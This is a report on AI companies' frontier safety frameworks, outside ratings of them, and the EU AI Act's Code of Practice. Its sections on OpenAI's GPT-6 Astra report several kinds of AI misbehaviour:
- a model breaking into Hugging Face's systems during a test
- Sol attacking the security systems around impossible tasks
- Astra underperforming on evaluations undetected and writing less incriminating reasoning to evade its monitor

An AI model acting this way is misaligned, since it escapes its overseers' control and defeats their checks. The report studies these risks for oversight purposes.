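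The company carries out a full assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the added capability could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It may skip the assessment when it releases a model only to a few trusted testers.

Google added the manipulation level in version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts." This is difficult to measure, because a tester can check whether a cyberattack worked, but a lasting change in many people's beliefs takes longer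 to observe and could have other causes.

For misalignment, the relevant level is called "Stealth and Situational Awareness." Stealth is the ability to act unnoticed, and situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Google DeepMind can accept a model at this level if safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second option is weak for this risk because a model that recognizes tests can behave well in them, so good behavior in tests is weak evidence of its tendencies elsewhere.

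To judge whether a model has reached its AI research levels, Google DeepMind also uses data about its own work. A criminal group might put more effort into extracting weapons knowledge from a model than the company's testers do, but few outsiders will try harder than Google to use it for AI research. If its models were dramatically speeding up research, Google would probably be among the first to notice.

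### Matching security to capability

Someone who steals a model's weights can bypass most other safeguards by removing the refusals and running the model without monitoring. Google DeepMind therefore recommends a security level for each critical capability level and applies it to unreleased models too. Version 3.1 of its framework raised the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+." According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this is the second level of RAND's scale plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

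Google DeepMind can accept security below the recommended level if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what other companies use for similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. If every developer used its rivals' security as the benchmark, none would have to reach the recommended level.

### When rivals have weaker safeguards

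OpenAI's framework has an explicit competitor clause. If a rival releases a High or Critical model, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only in the area of risk concerned. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it does so only partly, because a company's safeguards can be slightly better than a careless rival's and still be poor. Much also depends on how OpenAI judges overall risk. Once a dangerous model is freely available, each additional one may add little risk by itself, even if several together increase it greatly.

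In its ordinary release decisions, Google DeepMind judges whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable partly by considering what other public models can do and how well protected they are. It reasons that releasing another model adds little risk if similar ones have few safeguards. Google does not have to announce that it relied on this argument or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' releases in ordinary decisions, so it can give some weight to rivals' weak safeguards without using the clause.

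### GPT-6 Astra and the cyberattack threshold

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows how its framework works when a model reaches the highest level, Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the company's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level for cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

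The standard benchmark tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but partly from memory, which limited the benchmark's usefulness. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra far outperformed Sol on this test too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

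OpenAI's security experts also tested Astra's ability to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas or advice. After 29 hours, Astra could run its own code outside the browser's protective sandbox, though the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defenses. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It took less than 12 hours to develop an attack on the operating system that gave an ordinary user account full control.

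Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The Critical rating is therefore open to doubt, because it requires success against "many" well-defended critical systems. OpenAI took the more cautious view and applied the rating, even though it brought stricter requirements and delays.

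OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two dangers that Astra's safeguards had to address. A malicious user might direct Astra to carry out an attack, or Astra might carry one out without permission. The second danger was a recent concern because in July another OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Separate filters check conversations for dangerous content. Security professionals can apply to a restricted program called Daybreak Blue, which loosens these limits for defensive work. With that access, Astra completed 92% of tasks that involved writing an attack to prove a flaw was real, versus 2.4% without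 it.

To limit unauthorized actions, OpenAI built an automated monitor that reads Astra's written reasoning, watches what it does, and can pause or end a task. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would cheat on difficult or impossible tasks by attacking the security systems around them. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

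OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in the monitor. It runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can be over before the monitor intervenes. Astra also controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform on evaluations without getting caught, it succeeded. OpenAI points out that these failures mostly occurred when testers instructed the model to evade monitoring. Still, OpenAI was relying on written reasoning to supervise its first Critical model while that reasoning was becoming less reliable as evidence. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

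OpenAI released Astra on September 3, after the Safety Advisory Group had made its recommendation and the leadership had judged the safeguards sufficient. It is less clear whether the company followed its own framework. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the document in August and released Astra under the 2025 thresholds. It also did not halt all development. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then continued smaller projects under stricter controls and restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI can argue that it had worked out the necessary safeguards by then, but outsiders cannot check that argument against the 2025 framework because it contains no Critical standard.

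Two later decisions depended on more than the thresholds. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it was not good enough at staying within its instructions or telling users what it had done. In November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialized for finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. GPT-6 Astra also has a Critical rating but was released to the public, so the rating alone does not determine who gets access.

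### The same results under Google's rules

If a Gemini model had produced Astra's results, it would have reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks under Google DeepMind's framework. Staff would then have assessed whether it had reached the critical level, with no intermediate level to consider. If it had, the company would have needed a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk was acceptable, before releasing the model publicly.

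The biggest difference would have come before release. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against cyber misuse only for external deployment, although it protects the weights earlier. Its rules for internal use come from the separate levels for AI research and misalignment, and they apply only when that use is high-risk. OpenAI requires safeguards throughout the development of any model that is Critical for cybersecurity. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of an unreleased model, which is a strong argument for requiring safeguards before release.

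Google could also have cited Astra in its favor, as a comparable model that was already public. That argument would have been fairly weak, because Astra had extensive safeguards. The argument would be much stronger if another developer released a similar model with hardly any safeguards.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Five other large developers published frameworks in 2025. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and considered whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. If it would, and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would stop development. OpenAI says the framework helped shape its own five criteria.

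xAI's *Risk Management Framework* set numerical limits. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests and be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. These limits are easy to understand, but they measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on, and a model that passes could still be very dangerous in the hands of someone who removes them.

Microsoft first ran general benchmarks and examined a model for dangerous abilities only if it scored near the frontier. Amazon set one critical threshold for each risk and drew on the existing security of its cloud business. Nvidia scored each model's risk based on its abilities, intended use and autonomy.

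### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The frameworks rely on employees who find problems and feel free to report them. At OpenAI, two disputes in 2026 raised doubts about how well this was working. In one of them, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

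On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

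The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that also reviewed Anthropic's research. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

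The two accounts are partly compatible, because a researcher can have permission to work with an evaluator and still share something the company wanted to keep private. But evaluators depend on candid employees, who may say less if they cannot tell which disclosures could get them fired. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to investigate employees' reports of violations, but that promise does not establish how freely employees may talk to outsiders.

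Five weeks later OpenAI set up a formal channel for such contact. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, it announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure workspace, discussions with employees, a process for resolving disputes and rules on publication.

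## How outside assessors rate the company frameworks

A safety framework can fail because its rules are too weak or because the company does not follow them. Outsiders can judge the rules by reading the document, but most of the evidence about compliance stays inside the company.

In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year. They found that many frameworks leave the acceptable level of risk implicit. Outsiders have to infer it from what a company does after a worrying test result, such as restricting access or delaying a release.

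### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring), and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them).

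The researchers scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A score of 50% means decent information with important gaps. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider." The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave the four groups equal weight, so Anthropic's overall score of 34% is the average of its group scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

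| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analyzing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
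| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best practice combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and accept that AI companies have had far less time to develop their methods than airlines or nuclear operators. But companies could do much better now, since a developer that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median (see the table's last row).

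The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt risk officers, board committees and internal audits from older industries. In risk analysis, even the combined best practice reaches only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods for estimating these risks. The 54% figure may also be somewhat optimistic, because companies outside the five leading developers hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and it is easier for a company to make ambitious promises when it is unlikely to have to carry them out.

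Small differences in the ranking mean little. Anthropic leads OpenAI only because of its governance score. Averaged over the other three groups, OpenAI scores 33% and Anthropic 29%. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so they include credit for a promise to pause that Anthropic has since dropped.

### What the frameworks leave out

Hardly any company commits to looking for kinds of risk it has not already listed. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on this, and the other three scored at most 10%. An early version of OpenAI's framework did include a dedicated workstream for finding new risks.

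The frameworks also commonly lack a risk tolerance, a statement of how much risk a company will accept. SaferAI's example is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. No company combines severity and probability in this way. OpenAI puts rough figures on severe harm but does not say how likely such harm would have to be before it withheld a model. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether its safeguards are strong enough by its own standard.

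Safeguards against models escaping human control are the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. Most companies describe research they hope to do. Cohere leaves out autonomous AI because it considers studies of the danger methodologically immature. That is a reason to be uncertain about the risk, but it does not show that the risk is small.

All twelve companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. This gap mattered in 2026, when Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's assessment.

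Most of the frameworks that METR compared give conditions for halting a release, but none scored above 50% when SaferAI assessed how clear and binding their commitments to halt development were. These scores involve much judgment. OpenAI received 50% for promising to halt development at its Critical level, and xAI received the same score for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. SaferAI also gave no company more than 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, although xAI's limit of one answer per 20 restricted requests looks like such a target.

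Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks. In August 2025 xAI dropped a promise to have outside testers examine its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. The next month, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold that gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example. The new one mentions only substantial acceleration. Google DeepMind also began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks in release decisions. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause.

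GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that risks can accumulate unnoticed when companies judge their own against their rivals', and advises against treating this approach as best practice without much more scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both concerns are reasonable, and no company can resolve them alone, which is an argument for rules that apply to every developer.

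### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies as a whole. For its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, FLI staff collected evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. The areas include risk assessment, safety frameworks, current harms, and "existential safety," or preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

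Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the results across areas. The table includes earlier grades. Those for July 2025 come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The scores in brackets use the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0.

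| Company | July 2025, overall | December 2025, overall | July 2026, overall | July 2026, safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | F | D | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | D | D | F (0.65) | D |
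| DeepSeek | F | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

Between December and July, Meta rose from sixth to fourth in FLI's ranking and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI's apparent decline is trivial, because its score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Between the two rankings, FLI also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and a new member joined the panel. In existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and every other company an F.

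Anthropic's framework grade rose from C in July 2025 to B- a year later, even though the company dropped its promise to pause in between. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." But reviewers also credited the framework's detailed definitions, responsible officer and outside reviews, and the average of such judgments can rise even when a company abandons its strongest promise. According to the index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause.

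Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a D- on frameworks even though neither has published one. Reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and signing outside commitments.

### The graders' views and the companies' replies

The assessors have views of their own. SaferAI based its criteria on a model framework that three of the study's six authors had helped write. It had also helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. SaferAI discloses its work for G42 and publishes quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scores are too generous.

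FLI's panel includes Sneha Revanur, who leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known 2023 statement on AI risk. FLI keeps the panelists' individual grades confidential. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely, and whether the company answered FLI's own survey. Those two indicators measure agreement with a policy position and cooperation with the grader, so they are weak evidence of how safely a company operates.

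The assessments also overlap. FLI used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, and SaferAI's Malcolm Murray worked on both the SaferAI study and the *International AI Safety Report*, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems. They sometimes disagree, though. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta makes more explicit commitments, while FLI ranks Google DeepMind higher.

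Few companies have responded publicly to their grades. Five of the nine answered FLI's survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Mistral, which releases models that users can download and modify, did not. After coming last, it said the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Mistral has a point, because a developer cannot monitor or restrict a model that runs on someone else's computers. But Mistral could still test its models before release and publish thresholds for withholding them. At the Seoul summit in 2024, it promised to publish a framework, and it had not done so when FLI graded it.

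### Whether companies keep their promises

The broadest study of compliance covers promises made before most of the frameworks existed. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights and reporting what their models could do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched company documents for evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had kept its promises.

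The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest at 13%. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven of them scored zero.

These figures measure published evidence, so actual compliance may have been better. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate document, although only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Companies also have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and several signatories developed few models of their own. But the researchers relied entirely on what companies wrote about themselves, and the White House had set up no system for checking compliance, so a high score does not prove that a company kept its word.

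There is no comparable study of the frameworks themselves, only individual cases. SaferAI found that six signatories of the Seoul commitments had not published a framework: Mistral, Zhipu, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute. All six clearly broke their promise to publish one, and anyone can verify this.

In a more serious case, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing those results. Grok 4's abilities in cyberattack tests also exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds.

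Other lapses are known only because companies disclosed them, which can make those companies look worse than ones that stay silent. Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations were late and incomplete. OpenAI told FLI that outside testing of a model finished only after the company's staff had been using it widely, though OpenAI's framework did not necessarily forbid this.

FLI also found that no company had run a human uplift trial, like Calder's with 60 volunteers, on the flagship model FLI assessed. A model could therefore cross a threshold for helping novices without its developer knowing, and the developer would still appear to comply with its framework.

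### Evidence that a framework changed a release

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added extra protection against biological misuse to new models after inconclusive tests. The companies' frameworks call for this response, which makes it the best public evidence that frameworks influence companies. All three still released the models, however, and they might have added the safeguards without the frameworks, to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity.

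Stronger evidence would include a threshold set before testing, a result that crossed it, and records showing that the company had planned to release the model sooner or more widely but changed its plan because of the threshold. The evidence would be most convincing if executives had wanted to go ahead, the framework's rules had prevented them, and the company had lost money or its lead as a result.

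None of the best-known decisions of 2026 clearly passes this test. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, though no specific rule required it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not follow instructions reliably enough. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked it to.

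GPT-6 Astra is the closest example of a company's framework changing a release. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, added safeguards and released the model four weeks later. But OpenAI has not published its release plan from before that finding, and it was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor with access to dated drafts, internal recommendations and the final decision could tell whether the safeguards and timing resulted from the finding, the break-in or the earlier plan.

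Audits of this kind may be coming. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. To show whether a framework changed a release, the auditors will need to see how the company made its decision as well as the documents it prepared to justify it.

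## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union adopted the AI Act in June 2024. The Act makes some of what developers promise in their safety frameworks a legal duty. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including a foreign company that gives its model away. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the enforcement powers took effect a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

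Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Its rules for general-purpose models take up only six articles, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. The stricter rules begin at 100 times that compute, so the basic duties cover many models that are far from the frontier.

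Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current wording of these duties. A developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

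The first two duties do not apply to open models, which anyone can download, use, modify and share. An open model loses this exemption if it poses systemic risk.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines suggest a cut-off for fine-tuning compute of one third of the compute used to train the original model, a level few fine-tuning runs come close to.

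### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models.

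The Act presumes that a model has such advanced abilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The Commission may therefore learn of a model long before its release.

A developer can argue that its model is an exception. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that the argument must rest on what the model can do. If the Commission is not convinced, the stricter rules apply.

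The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. This power could cover a capable distilled model whose official compute total is small. Starting six months after designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but the request must include new reasons.

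Developers of models with systemic risk have four additional duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke dangerous behavior
- to assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks

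It is unclear how far these duties apply before a model is released. They cover risks from a model's development, but the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. The Commission's FAQ indicates that the Act also covers internal uses that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Act would therefore cover an unreleased model that answers customers' questions, but might not cover one that only helps with the company's own research. This question could matter in the investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that the Commission reportedly plans.

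### From listing risks to setting limits

The four additional duties take up less than a page of the Act. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), takes 40 pages to explain how to carry them out. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and published the result on July 10, 2025.

A developer that signs this chapter must first write a safety framework. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must also forecast when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built, and check at least once a year whether it has followed the framework.

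The next step is to identify risks. Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must then look for other risks, and the Code lists examples to consider, from public mental health to the concentration of power. The Code requires more here than most companies had promised in their own frameworks.

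For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate." A signatory can therefore comply without setting a numerical risk tolerance.

The developer must also define "risk tiers," which work much like capability thresholds. They must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. A developer may use other criteria for less common risks, but the four main risks always require tiers. Anthropic signed the Code, so it must set a tier for cyberattacks in the framework it gives the AI Office, although its Responsible Scaling Policy has none.

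The Code also requires a safety margin. Suppose that novices using Calder's model complete 1.8 times as many laboratory steps as those using a search engine, just short of Calder's threshold of 2. The model passes under Calder's own rules, but the Code requires Calder to allow for the possibility that its testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, that later improvements will make the model more capable, and that users will get around the safeguards. Calder might therefore treat any result above 1.5 as crossing the threshold. It chooses the size of the margin but must justify it to the AI Office.

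If the developer judges a risk unacceptable, it may not continue to develop, release or use the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. The Code has no competitor clause. The nearest equivalent is a security exemption for models less capable than one anybody can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. For other models, security must at least withstand insiders and a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

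### Outside evaluators

A signatory must test its model thoroughly. Under the Code, 20 business days is a suitable period for most evaluations. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse it. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from trivial gains, and the developer must see no new way for it to cause harm. This spares developers from repeating expensive tests for every minor release. However, a model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

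The second exception applies when a developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then treat the lack of outside testing as an additional source of uncertainty. This exception is easier to exploit than the first because a developer that offers evaluators poor terms may well find nobody, although it has to explain its search to the AI Office.

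After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against researchers who follow basic rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. These requirements improve on the companies' own frameworks, but the limit on delays covers only research done through this access, which comes too late to influence the decision to release the model.

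### The Model Report

The developer collects its findings in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what would make that conclusion wrong, and how the developer decided to go ahead. It must include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use the samples to check, for example, whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused. The report must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements.

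A developer must send the AI Office the report by the day of release, redacting only what national security law requires. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one first. It generally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before a developer releases a model, so the Code does not create a licensing system. The developer can release the model on the same day that officials first see the evidence.

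The public sees much less, because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out commercially sensitive information. Anthropic's own policy goes further on this point, committing the company to publish regular Risk Reports whether or not publication is necessary.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

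When a model contributes to serious harm, directly or indirectly, the deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

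The reporting period begins when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in a serious incident. For a company with poor monitoring, the period may therefore begin late, although the Code also requires companies to look for incidents in places such as news reports and social media. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a developer should report what it knows and record what it does not. The developer then sends further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

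### Who has signed

The Commission and a board of EU member states have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance with the Act. Signatories can follow it instead of designing their own method, which reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But following the Code does not prove that a developer has complied with the law, because under the Act only formal European standards create a presumption of compliance.

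In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list. Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies at the start, and the Commission's page does not explain the difference. A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

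Mistral signed the code but has not published a safety framework, which may be consistent with the code's terms. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, and it requires them to give their full framework to the AI Office but not to publish it.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Refusing does not release Meta from any legal duty. Non-signatories must show "alternative adequate means of compliance," which the Commission assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that these companies compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. The Code is therefore likely to serve as the standard even for companies that refused to sign it.

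### What the AI Office can do

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers. If these are not enough to establish whether a developer has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model's programming interface or source code.

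If the Commission finds a problem, it can order the developer to comply with the Act or, after an evaluation has raised serious concerns, to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Before giving such orders, it may hold talks with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. A developer also risks a fine if it withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model.

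For a leading developer, losing access to the EU market could cost more than a fine. However, most of these powers apply after release. A recall can stop a company from offering a model through its own servers, but it cannot retrieve weights that users have downloaded. For open models, the developer's own assessment before release therefore matters most.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

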